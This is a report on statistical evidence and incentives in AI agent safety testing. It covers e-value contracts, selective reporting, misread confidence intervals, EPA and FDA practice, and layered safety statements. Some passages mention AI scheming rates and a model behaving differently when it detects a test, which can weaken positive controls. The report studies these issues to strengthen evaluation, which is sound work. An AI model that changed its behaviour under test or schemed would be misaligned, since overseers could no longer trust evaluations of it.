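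Aleksey Tetenov proposed the rule that the error rate should not exceed the cost of the test divided by the reward in a 2016 working paper, *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*. Bates and colleagues explain that this protects a regulator that does not know what share of applicants have bad products. If there are enough applicants with bad products, any rule that lets them profit will do more harm than good.

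The profit from approval varies a lot between products. Tetenov calculated that an error rate of up to 15% would be low enough to deter bluffing for an average drug. Bates and colleagues considered unusually profitable drugs and assumed that the trials cost only $50 million. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval. Testing one would lose money on average if approval were worth $10 billion, but gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, a $10 billion placebo would have an expected profit of $444 million. These calculations leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, which all make bluffing less attractive.

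### Using evidence as a licence

A regulator could also base the size of the reward on the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues do this with e-values. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, which here is that the agent is unsafe, meaning that it fails at least once in 1,000 sessions.

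Under the contract, the developer pays for the test and is licensed to earn at most the cost of the test multiplied by the e-value. If the agent is unsafe, the e-value averages no more than one, so the developer cannot expect to earn more than it paid. Bates and colleagues prove that any contract that removes the expected profit from bad products must have this form.

One suitable e-value is the probability of the test result if the agent fails once in 10,000 sessions, divided by the probability of the same result if the agent fails once in 1,000. This is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio used so far. The table applies it to a test of 3,000 sessions costing $1 million.

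| Failures | Chance if the agent fails once in 1,000 | Most the developer may earn | Contribution to expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | $14.9 million | $741,000 |
| 1 | 14.9% | $1.5 million | $222,000 |
| 2 | 22.4% | $149,000 | $33,000 |
| 3 or more | 57.7% | Up to $15,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | 100% | | $1,000,000 |

An unsafe developer expects to earn exactly what the test costs. A developer with an acceptable agent expects to earn about $11.4 million, because the agent has a 74% chance of a clean run.

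The developer may choose its own e-value, as long as it does so before the test. If it has a good agent and a $1 billion market, its best choice is one that lets it earn the full $1 billion if the agent passes a test with a 0.1% error rate, and gives it no licence otherwise. This is the same standard as Tetenov's, but the regulator does not have to estimate the size of the market. That is useful with a new AI product, because the developer probably knows its value much better than any official does.

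Regulators rarely cap profits, and the FDA does not. For AI, capping the number of users or sessions might be a workable substitute, and it would also limit the harm from a wrong approval.

Staged limits of this kind need rules for evidence that arrives over time. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to developers that watch their results and stop testing whenever they like. It uses an e-process, a running score that remains a valid e-value whatever stopping rule the developer follows. For example, an unsafe agent's score has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

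The regulator can therefore attach rewards to milestones. It divides each reward by the score needed to earn it and keeps the sum of the results at or below the entry cost. With an entry cost of $1 million, it could grant access to a $5 million market at a score of 10 and a further $50 million market at 100. Each milestone contributes $500,000 to the sum. The agent would reach them after 2,558 and 5,115 sessions if it never failed. A later failure would lower the score but not cancel a reward already earned.

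Chugg and colleagues assume that the developer pays once at the start and nothing for later rounds. The earlier sequential contract by Bates and colleagues allows for costs in each round, but the two sides have to fix the maximum number of rounds beforehand. In both versions, every result has to count towards the score, because a developer that could discard bad early results and restart for free would defeat the contract.

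### What a willingness to test reveals

A company's decision to run an expensive test is evidence about its private beliefs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows how a regulator can learn about those beliefs without asking for the company's prior, which the company might misreport.

Suppose a test costs C, approval is worth R and the error rate is τ. A company that expects at least to break even must believe that its chance of approval is at least C/R. Bad products can contribute at most τ to that chance. Dividing one by the other gives

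probability that an approved product is bad ≤ τR/C

This is the probability under the company's own beliefs. Even if those beliefs are wrong, the same limit holds for the expected share of bad products among approvals, as long as the companies that run tests are not losing money overall.

To keep that share below 25%, the regulator should set the error rate at a quarter of C/R. For the $1 billion agent with a $1 million test, this is 0.025%, which requires 8,290 clean sessions. At a 5% error rate, the formula gives a limit of 5,000%, which is useless because no share can exceed 100%.

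Loosening an approval standard slightly can greatly increase the share of approved products that are ineffective. In one of the paper's examples, approval is worth 100 times the cost of a trial. Only 1% of companies have a promising drug, with an 80% chance of working, and the rest know that theirs is ineffective. If an ineffective drug has just under a 1% chance of approval, only the promising companies run trials, and about 3% of approved drugs are ineffective. At 1%, the other companies can break even, and if they all run trials, the share rises to about 93%. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 abandoned drug candidates for every one that enters a final-stage trial. Ineffective approvals could rise in a similar way in AI if developers have many weak versions of a system that they could submit.

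A standard can also be too strict. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let the company choose the size of its trial, and they count the good products that never reach the market. They identify a critical error rate at which a company whose product is only as good as existing ones would just break even. Below that rate, companies with worse products already stay away, so a stricter standard would prevent no bad approvals and would discourage some companies with good products, especially products with small markets.

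They compared the model with public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. The usual 5% standard was close to the critical rate for drugs with roughly median revenue. For cancer drugs earning about $5 billion, the critical rate was between 10% and 20%. Tetenov's simpler rule gives a similar answer, since the median fixed cost of $648 million is 13% of $5 billion. The match isn't strong support for the model, because the cost and revenue figures are rough and vary widely. It may also arise because companies choose their prices and trials to suit the 5% rule, as Hossain and colleagues suggest.

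### Why cheap private tests weaken the argument

Drug trials cost millions and their results reach the regulator, but an AI test can cost much less and its results can go unreported. Suppose a simulated session costs $1 and a test uses 3,000 sessions, for a total of $3,000. With a reward of $1 billion, Tetenov's rule would require an error rate of 3 in a million. The regulator could also infer almost nothing about the developer's beliefs from its willingness to spend $3,000. The developer may have spent far more on building the agent, but that money is already spent when it decides whether to test.

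A developer can also repeat a cheap test in private until it gets the result it wants. With a 5% error rate, an unsafe agent has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. The developer would need 20 tries on average to get a pass, so at $1 million per try it would still make about $980 million. If sessions cost $1 and the developer abandoned each run at the first failure, it could produce a clean run of 3,000 sessions for about $19,000. It could then write an accurate-looking confidence statement about an agent it knew to be unsafe.

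Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, a good threshold discourages companies from manipulating their results only to the extent that data are costly to collect.

In theory, a regulator could respond with a much stricter standard. If it required 13,800 clean sessions in a row, an agent that failed once in 1,000 sessions would need about a billion to get such a run by luck, which would cost as much as approval is worth. An agent that failed once in 10,000 would need only about 30,000. The standard would therefore separate the two agents even if developers could retry privately without limit, because only the developer of the better agent could pass for much less than approval is worth.

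This solution fails if the developer writes the test. The developer could simulate only polite users with simple requests, so that an agent that fails once in 1,000 real sessions fails once in 100,000 simulated ones. That agent would have a 97% chance of passing a 3,000-session test on the first try and an 87% chance of passing a 13,800-session test.

The economic models exclude this kind of manipulation by assuming that the evidence comes from a known statistical process that depends on the quality of the product, and that the company cannot influence the evidence in any other way. Their evidence about real companies comes from medicine. Chugg and colleagues do cite a 2026 paper on contracts for AI services, by Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, but it addresses a different problem, in which a provider secretly replaces its model with a worse one.

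### Registration and outside testing

A developer can choose its error rate as well as a convenient prior if it repeats a test privately and reports only the best result. Reporting the best of 20 runs is just as selective as basing a prior on the developer's safest earlier agent. This contradicts an argument often made by people who prefer confidence statements, that a developer can choose its prior but not its error rate.

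Selective reporting also distorts Bayesian estimates. If a developer does a single run of 3,000 sessions and it is clean, the two-grade prior gives a 1.7% probability that the agent is unsafe. If the developer does 20 such runs and reports only the best one, which is clean, the correct probability is about 14%, because an unsafe agent would produce at least one clean run 64% of the time and an acceptable agent almost always would. A regulator that knew only about the clean run would calculate 1.7% whatever prior the developer had reported.

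A prior is in one respect easier to police than selective reporting of test runs, because the developer has to disclose the prior and a sceptical reader can replace it with another. The reader cannot correct for 19 undisclosed runs. Without some control over testing, a confidence statement from a developer with a stake in the result deserves no more trust than that developer's prior.

Registration provides some of that control. The developer files its test plan before the first session and must report every registered run, much as the FDA expects a sponsor to fix its prior and success criterion before a trial. This provides the advance commitment that Andrews and Shapiro's model assumes. But a developer could still run the test in secret and register it afterwards as if it were new.

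Outside testing closes that gap if the tester draws new sessions that the developer has not seen. An unsafe agent that passed private testing by chance would still have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 new sessions. Private testing could also help, because a developer that honestly screened its agents would submit fewer unsafe ones. If an agent passed both one private test and the outside test, the probability that it is unsafe would fall from 20% to about 0.1%. The outside tester also chooses the simulated users, so the developer cannot make the test easier.

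An outside tester could also charge for each attempt. At a 5% error rate, the fee would have to be at least $50 million to deter a developer with a $1 billion reward from submitting an agent that should fail in the hope that it passes by chance. That fee would also keep out small developers with good agents, which is the harm Hossain and colleagues warn about. Lowering the error rate seems better when sessions are cheap. At $1 a session, the 0.1% standard takes 6,905 clean sessions instead of 2,995, which adds less than $4,000 and reduces the necessary fee to $1 million. But an agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions would pass only half the time.

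If no outside tester is available, the developer should at least pool all its runs on the same version of the agent. In 20 runs of 3,000 sessions each, an agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions would fail about 60 times, far too often for a regulator to mistake it for an acceptable agent.

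## How people read intervals, probabilities and verbal ratings

Readers can misinterpret a figure that a developer has calculated correctly. Psychologists have tested how people read confidence intervals, error bars and probability words, mostly with students, researchers, clinicians and members of the public. Regulators also have habits, such as always using an upper bound or a fixed error rate, that can affect a decision even when everyone understands the figures.

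### Confidence intervals

For *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave psychology students and researchers at Dutch universities a paper questionnaire. In it, a fictitious professor reports that the 95% confidence interval for a mean runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Participants marked six statements about this result true or false. All six were false, and the instructions said that this was possible. The table shows how many people marked each one true.

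| Statement | 442 first-year students | 34 master's students | 118 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean has at least a 95% probability of being above 0 | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| It has less than a 5% probability of being 0 | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that it is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| It has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
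| In repeated experiments, it would lie between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The researchers accepted an average of 3.45 of the six false statements. The first-year students, who had never taken a class on statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of researchers rejected all six, and those who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better.

The fourth statement is the "fundamental confidence fallacy" described earlier. A regulator who makes this mistake could badly overestimate the safety of an agent that passes its test, especially if most agents that developers submit are unsafe.

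Miller and Ulrich criticized the study, suggesting that participants may have read the statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that nothing in the data supports this. They added that the alternative readings only restate the definition of a confidence interval and have no implications for where the true value lies.

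A more serious problem is that the questionnaire could not distinguish false beliefs from guesses. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the six statements would accept three on average and reject all six 1.6% of the time, which is close to the researchers' results. At least 21% of the researchers also contradicted themselves: 59% accepted that the mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, but only 38% accepted that it has at least a 95% probability of being above 0, which follows from the first claim. The study is good evidence that many researchers do not know what a confidence interval means, but weaker evidence that they share a particular misunderstanding.

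*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a Spanish replication that added two statements the researchers considered correct. First-year students accepted the correct and incorrect statements equally often. Master's students accepted the correct ones more often, especially after the researchers removed answers that the students would have preferred to leave blank. Training therefore seems to help more than the Dutch results suggest. But errors are common in other surveys. Over 90% of the 1,479 people Lyu and colleagues surveyed in China accepted at least one false statement. In several American surveys of medical residents and nursing teachers, between 12% and 46% answered questions about confidence intervals correctly.

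The review also describes how many researchers wrongly believe that if they repeated a study, the new average would fall inside the original 95% interval about 95% of the time. The true figure is about 83%, because chance affects both results. An auditor who reruns an evaluation with the same sample size should expect the new score to fall outside the developer's interval about one time in six, even if the developer did everything right.

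Intervals still have advantages over a bare significance test. Fidler found that 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. Coulson and colleagues showed 330 published researchers two compatible results, one significant and one not, in different formats. Among those who saw confidence intervals, 95% of the people who interpreted them without mentioning significance correctly saw the results as similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. If a developer reports "no significant increase in failures" after an update, readers may therefore conclude that failures did not increase, and an interval for the increase would make that mistake less likely.

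### Error bars in model-release charts

Developers often show uncertainty as error bars on a chart, but readers first have to know what the bars represent. As Cumming, Fidler and Vaux explain in *Error bars in experimental biology*, some bars describe the spread of the data, while others help readers judge whether two groups differ.

In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked published researchers in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to adjust a chart on a website until two averages looked only just significantly different. The 473 respondents often made serious errors, and many did not adequately distinguish standard-error bars from confidence intervals.

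The same confusion could easily arise with AI results. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, developers who draw error bars usually extend them one standard error in each direction. Its author, Ian Arawjo, found only one report, from the evaluation organisation METR, that used 95% intervals.

Suppose the agent developer compares how often two versions of its agent ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. The old version asks in 800 of 1,000 sessions and the new one in 830 of another 1,000.

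| | Old version | New version | Do the bars overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 80.0% | 83.0% | |
| One standard error each way | 78.7% to 81.3% | 81.8% to 84.2% | No |
| 95% confidence interval | 77.5% to 82.5% | 80.7% to 85.3% | Yes |

The 95% interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.4 to 6.4 percentage points, so the new version might be no better. If they were equally good, a gap of three points or more in either direction would appear about 8% of the time. But the chart with standard errors shows a clear gap, and a reader could easily conclude from it that the new version is better.

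Shorter error bars look more certain because they leave out more of the plausible values. Standard-error bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time. If two standard-error bars of equal length just touch, equally good systems would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with 95% intervals by assuming that any overlap means the difference is not significant. When two 95% intervals of equal length just touch, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so the difference can still be significant when the intervals overlap moderately.

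Belia and colleagues also found that researchers overlooked whether the two averages came from separate groups or the same one. This matters when a developer tests both versions on the same 1,000 tasks. Suppose the new version asks for confirmation in 50 tasks where the old one does not, and the old one asks in 20 where the new one does not. The scores and their separate bars on the chart would stay the same, but the 95% interval for the difference would now be 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the new version is clearly better on tasks of this kind.

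In *Inference by Eye* (2005), Cumming and Finch advise readers to look for error bars that relate directly to the effect they care about. For a comparison of two versions, this means an error bar on the difference between them.

Arawjo also proposes fading the ends of the bars when plotting AI results, because a hard edge encourages people to treat values just inside it as possible and values just outside it as impossible. He cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher in which people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, where the colour fades beyond the 95% interval. Arawjo's version fades at the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals, but he does not report testing it on readers.

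### Probability words

Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but people disagree about what they mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed scale in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por had people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability each one conveyed. The estimates departed from the IPCC's scale for probability words even when readers had the scale in front of them. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues then studied 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Readers generally took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers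 printed the numerical range beside each word, readers' estimates moved closer to the intended probabilities.

Because of this bias, a reader told that serious harm is "very unlikely" may imagine a higher probability than the developer meant, and may take "very likely to be safe" as a weaker claim than intended. Readers also disagree more about "likely" than about "unlikely", which supports Barrett and colleagues' advice to state the probability of harm instead of the probability of safety.

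Printing the standard numerical range beside a verbal rating helps only if the range is narrow enough for the decision. The agent developer estimated a 1.7% probability that its agent is unsafe. It could deploy if that probability was at most 2.0% with a loss ratio of 50, or at most 1.0% with a loss ratio of 100. "Very unlikely (0 to 10%)" includes both limits, so a reader who understands the rating still cannot tell whether the developer should deploy.

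In a paper for an IPCC meeting, Budescu (2016) suggested reducing this problem by keeping the standard words but letting authors print a narrower range when the evidence supports one. For example, "likely" might normally mean 60% to 85%, but an author could write "likely (65% to 75%)". The agent developer could write "very unlikely (1.7%)" and report how the figure changes with the prior. Under the EU's code of practice, it could also write "unlikely" with no number, but these experiments support that format least.

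### Stated uncertainty and trust

A developer may worry that a wide interval will make its report look unreliable. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this concern in five experiments, including a preregistered replication with a national sample (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). They gave people facts and figures with or without a statement of uncertainty, then asked how much they trusted the figures and their source.

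People saw the figures as less certain when they read about the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers had described the uncertainty in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that giving the public numerical uncertainty is fine, because people become less confident in the number, as they should, without losing trust in its source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) gave statistics about COVID-19 to 10,519 people in several countries and similarly found that a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

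These results weaken the argument for leaving out intervals to protect a developer's reputation. However, the experiments measured what people said about trust after reading a short text, not whether an official would approve a product. A regulator also has more reason than most readers to distrust a developer that profits from approval, and might see a wide interval as either honest or a sign of weak testing. Reporting the number of trials would help the regulator decide which.

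### How far this applies to AI regulators

The review of 55 studies excluded laypeople and covered more than 15,000 participants, including students, researchers, clinicians, pharmacists, statisticians and journal editors. It lists no regulators or auditors among its study populations. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, comes closer because intelligence analysts write for government decision-makers, but it covers probability words, not confidence bounds.

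Statistical experts make mistakes too, and they are probably the best guide to how a regulator's technical staff would perform. Lytsy and colleagues asked whether a statistically significant result proves a hypothesis, and whether it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered both questions correctly. Hoekstra and colleagues cite similar errors among statisticians at drug companies, the people who prepare submissions to regulators.

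The tests may still exaggerate how badly a regulator would do. Hoekstra's participants were told not to use outside information and had little at stake, although first-year students with all answers correct could win 50 euros in a raffle. A regulator can consult colleagues, look up definitions and ask the developer for the counts. These options should help a technical reviewer more than a senior official who sees only a short summary and has to choose yes or no. For that official, the studies of the public and of general practitioners may be more relevant. Tam and colleagues found that only 29% of 247 Australian general practitioners correctly interpreted a result with a p-value of 0.05.

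AI regulators therefore seem likely to make these mistakes, but the experiments do not show how often they would do so or how often a mistake would change a decision. Someone who wrongly believes that a bound of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% probability of being right may make the same choice as someone who understands it. Developers and regulators could test this by giving two versions of the same report to different officials and comparing their decisions.

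### Upper bounds in cancer regulation

A regulator's standard practice can matter as much as its staff's understanding. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses "unit risk", a common measure of how dangerous a substance is. The EPA defines it as the upper bound on the extra lifetime risk of cancer from continuous exposure to a given concentration, according to the Mercatus Center, an American policy research centre.

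Nichols and Zeckhauser described in 1986 how the EPA arrived at such figures. The agency aimed for a "plausible upper bound" and made cautious choices at several stages. The table gives some of their examples, which concern different substances and so should not be multiplied together.

| Stage | Cautious choice | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Early figures for benzene from one type of chemical plant | About 5 times the EPA's final figure |
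| Exposure | Weather data from a city with unusually poor dispersion | More than 50% too high on average, according to industry |
| Fitting a curve to the data | A 95% limit instead of the best-fitting value | Usually 2 to 3 times higher |
| Moving from animals to people | Scaling doses by surface area instead of weight | About 13 times higher for mice and 6 times for rats |

When risks to people were estimated from tests on mice, the 95% confidence limit was often only a small part of the total caution. It usually added a factor of two or three, less than the choice of how to scale the dose from a mouse to a person. Similarly, an auditor who checks only the confidence level of an AI safety estimate may miss assumptions that affect the estimate much more, about how often users will meet a dangerous situation or how much damage a failure will do.

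The effects of cautious assumptions also multiply, as the errors did in the earlier estimates of damage from cyber attacks. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which two options for each of three assumptions produced risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

They wrote that the EPA's senior officials usually saw only the upper bound and rarely a range or a most likely value. In most cases, the lower bound was zero. The National Academies similarly report that the EPA's cancer group set the lower bound at zero unless direct human evidence showed otherwise. An official who saw only the upper bound would not know that the substance might be harmless.

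Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report several estimates with the probability that each is correct, and officials to use the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 in 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it does so in 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.000019

or about 2 in 100,000. This is about a fifth of the cautious estimate but almost twice the most likely one, because the average takes account of the small chance that the higher estimate is right.

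They worried particularly about comparing cautious estimates with ordinary ones. In 1985, the EPA decided to cut the lead in petrol, which it expected to reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous blood lead levels by 150,000. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had extrapolated the benzene risk from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than the public's, but counted lead's effects only at or near real levels of exposure. Comparing the two figures therefore made benzene look worse than it should have.

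The EPA went ahead with the lead rule anyway. Even the cautious estimate for benzene emissions from service stations was below four cancer cases a year, and further analysis suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene overall. The case shows that the EPA used different levels of caution for two risks, but not that this led to a bad decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser also infer the stronger claim that using upper bounds may increase the total risk to the public. They support it with cost figures suggesting that the US government spent much more to save a life through cancer rules than through ordinary safety rules.

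The EPA later moved away from some of its highest risk estimates. Finkel reports that the agency's proposed re-evaluations of substances such as arsenic and dioxin all lowered the estimated risk, generally by a factor of about 10. The earlier estimates may have been too high, but the reductions do not show that the new ones were right.

An AI regulator could make a similarly unfair comparison between a new agent and the system it would replace. Suppose records show that human assistants take an unauthorised, irreversible action in 1 of 2,000 sessions. The agent's 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 makes it look twice as dangerous, while its posterior mean with a uniform prior, about 1 in 3,000, makes it look safer. The regulator needs the same kind of estimate for both, and should check that the agent and the assistants handled similar sessions.

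### Fixed error rates in drug approval

By convention, drug regulators allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would cause the least harm for different diseases. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

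Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the details in an earlier working paper with the same title. They choose the size of the trial and the passing score together, to minimise the expected harm to patients. If half of all new drugs work, the expected harm is proportional to

Nα + kNβ + n(1 + γkN)

Here N is the number of people with the disease, α is the chance of approving an ineffective drug, β is the chance of rejecting an effective one, and n is the number of patients in each of the trial's two groups. The ratio k compares the harm of the disease with the harm of side effects. The constant γ, set at 0.00004, represents the harm from delay that each extra trial patient adds when the drug works.

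The first two terms are the harms from wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a drug. The third is the harm to patients who take an ineffective drug during the trial and to everyone who has to wait for an effective one. A larger trial reduces both kinds of error but increases the third term.

Montazerhodjat and Lo used 2010 US data to measure a disease's severity. They added its deaths to the years people lived with disability because of it, then divided by the number of people who had it or died from it. The average severity of side effects from medical treatment, measured the same way, was 0.07. Pancreatic cancer had a severity of 0.71, so wrongly rejecting a drug for it is about ten times as harmful as wrongly approving one.

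| Disease | Severity | Error rate with the least expected harm | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

They also calculated that a conventional trial, with a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of approving an effective drug, would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. All 25 diseases they studied were more severe than that.

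The data on deaths and disability are measurements, but the error rates also depend on several assumptions, including that all drugs have the same average side effects and that half of them work. If only one in ten candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the same method would give an error rate of about 4%, close to the conventional rate, instead of 27.9%. A regulator could therefore accept all of the disease data and still reject the higher figure.

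The case for adjusting the standard to the consequences does not depend on those exact figures. In the running example, the business with low-stakes work should accept an agent that fails at most once in 3,000 sessions, even though an unsafe agent would pass that test 20% of the time. At a loss ratio of 100, even no failures in 3,000 sessions would not be enough to accept the agent. A regulator that applied the usual 5% standard in both cases would be too strict in the first and too lenient in the second.

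## Writing the statement and auditing it

A developer does not have to choose between a confidence statement and a risk estimate. It can report both in layers, starting with the figures that need the fewest assumptions, so that a reader who rejects the developer's prior can still use its test result. With the developer's latest figures, the full statement for the agent could read:

> We ran 3,000 sessions, each with a separate task and simulated user drawn at random from our pool. A session failed if the agent took an action that the user had not authorised and could not undo. No session failed. At 95% confidence (one-sided), the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 sessions. We fixed the number of sessions in advance and ran the test once. An agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions, which we call acceptable, is about 15 times as likely to produce this result as one that fails once in 1,000,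 which we call unsafe. Two of our ten comparable earlier agents were unsafe, so we began with a 20% probability that this one is. After the test, we put it at 1.7%. A reader who began at 10% would reach 0.7%, and one who began at 50% would reach 6.3%. We estimate that an unsafe agent would do $500 million of extra harm in a year, including harm to the public, and that delaying an acceptable one would cost $5 million. At this 100-to-1 ratio, we would release the agent if the probability that it is unsafe were 1.0% or less. Our estimate is above that limit, so we will run another 3,000 sessions before deciding. No simulated user tried to trick the agent, and the figures do not apply to later versions or new tools. Our scoring software found all 59 unsafe actions that we planted in the logs, but it could still miss up to 5% of such actions. Even an acceptable agent would take about 1,000 unsafe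 actions a year.

A regulator that received only the test result might approve this agent, although its own developer thinks the evidence is too weak.

The alternative priors should be ones that real readers might hold, and at least one should be less favourable than the developer's. It also helps to report the prior at which the decision would change, which here is about 13%. Anyone who, before the test, put the probability that the agent was unsafe below that figure would now release it. Readers can then argue about whether the probability is above or below 13%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact prior.

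### Who should see each layer

| Layer | Public report | Auditor's file | Regulator's confidential file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Event, unit, counts and bound | Raw logs, scoring rules, dated test plan, list of every run | The auditor's findings |
| Strength of evidence | The ratio and its two failure rates | Results from reference models | Ratios for other failure rates |
| Estimate | Prior, posterior and alternatives, always together | Records of the ten earlier agents | A summary of those records |
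| Costs | Whose losses the developer counted | How it calculated them | Dollar figures and the loss ratio |
| Limits | Kinds of use it did not test | Details of each gap | Details of each gap |

The counts and the likelihood ratio are suitable for publication because anyone can use them to check the arithmetic, and they are of little use to an attacker. A detailed list of untested attacks could help an attacker, so the public version should be more general. The raw logs are less suitable because they may contain commercial secrets or dangerous material, and few readers outside an audit could use them.

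The dollar figures belong in the regulator's file for a different reason. They show what a delay would cost the developer and how much harm it expects its product to do. A developer that had to publish its harm estimate would be tempted to lower it, since injured users could quote it in court. The regulator needs the developer's real estimate and can substitute its own.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers have only a narrow right to redact an outside evaluator's report, and that the evaluator say whether a redaction is material to the conclusions. For example, removing the number of failures would make the agent's bound impossible to check, while removing the text of a dangerous prompt would not affect it.

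### What an assurance engineer would add

In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticised AI safety cases for taking their name from safety-critical industries while departing from much of those industries' practice. According to the paper, the vast majority of AI safety cases analyse risk in words rather than numbers, and they tend to argue that a finished model is safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, relies on engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is one step among many.

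AI developers also lack the standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. Carmakers, for example, can follow an international standard that defines safety integrity levels, which set how much risk reduction a component must achieve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests developing equivalents for AI, but acknowledges long-standing reservations about such levels. The agent's developer chose 1 in 1,000 itself, so it should explain that choice in its statement.

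Assurance engineers also expect someone to own the residual risk, which is the risk left after the developer has tried to reduce it, and either accept it or commit more resources to reducing it. The paper's AI example is a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An auditor would want to know who accepted the remaining scheming and what denominator the rate uses. In the running example, a named person should accept the 1,000 unsafe actions a year that even an acceptable agent would take.

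British safety regulation also requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At roughly $50,000 each, the 1,000 unsafe actions would cost about $50 million a year. If a permission check could halve the number of unsafe actions for $2 million, the developer would have to add it even if the agent had already met its numerical target.

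*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends the same principle for catastrophes so severe that multiplying probability by severity seems to give an infinite risk. The developer's deployment rule has this problem too, because no amount of testing is enough if the loss ratio is infinite. Someone applying the principle still has to decide what cost would be grossly disproportionate to preventing a catastrophe of that size.

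### Kaur's template and the positive control

Kaur wants developers to complete the 22-field template once for each model and category of harm, before the result enters a safety case. Many of the fields can be calculated from others, so an auditor should look first at those that can't: the trial unit, the exact counts, the correlation between trials, and how often the procedure provokes harm from unsafe and from acceptable models.

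When trials are correlated, the template calls for both an exact bound computed from the actual number of trials and a bound that allows for the clustering, such as the beta-binomial bound described earlier.

The developer needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, to measure how often the procedure detects an unsafe model. If red-teamers cannot provoke harm from this model, their failure to provoke it from a new one is little evidence that the new one is safe. Laboratories almost never publish how often their procedures provoke harm from such reference models, according to Kaur.

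Suppose a developer provokes harm in 18 of 20 independent campaigns against unsafe reference models and in two of 20 against acceptable models. At these rates, the 90% and 10% used earlier, one clean campaign cuts the odds that a new model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But with only 20 campaigns per group, the true rate could be as low as 72% for unsafe models and as high as 28% for acceptable ones, using a 95% bound for each. A clean campaign would then cut the odds by a factor of only 2.5. A developer that cannot measure the rate for acceptable models can use an upper bound on it, which Kaur notes is the cautious choice.

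The control can also mislead. If the new model behaves differently when it detects a test, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high for the new model. A model deliberately trained to be dangerous may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident.

The unsafe actions planted in the agent's logs are a positive control for the scoring software. If the software caught only 80% of unsafe actions, the bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800. Finding all 59 planted actions shows, at 95% confidence, that the software catches at least 95% of unsafe actions, which raises the bound to about 1 in 950. This holds only if the planted actions are as hard to spot as real ones.

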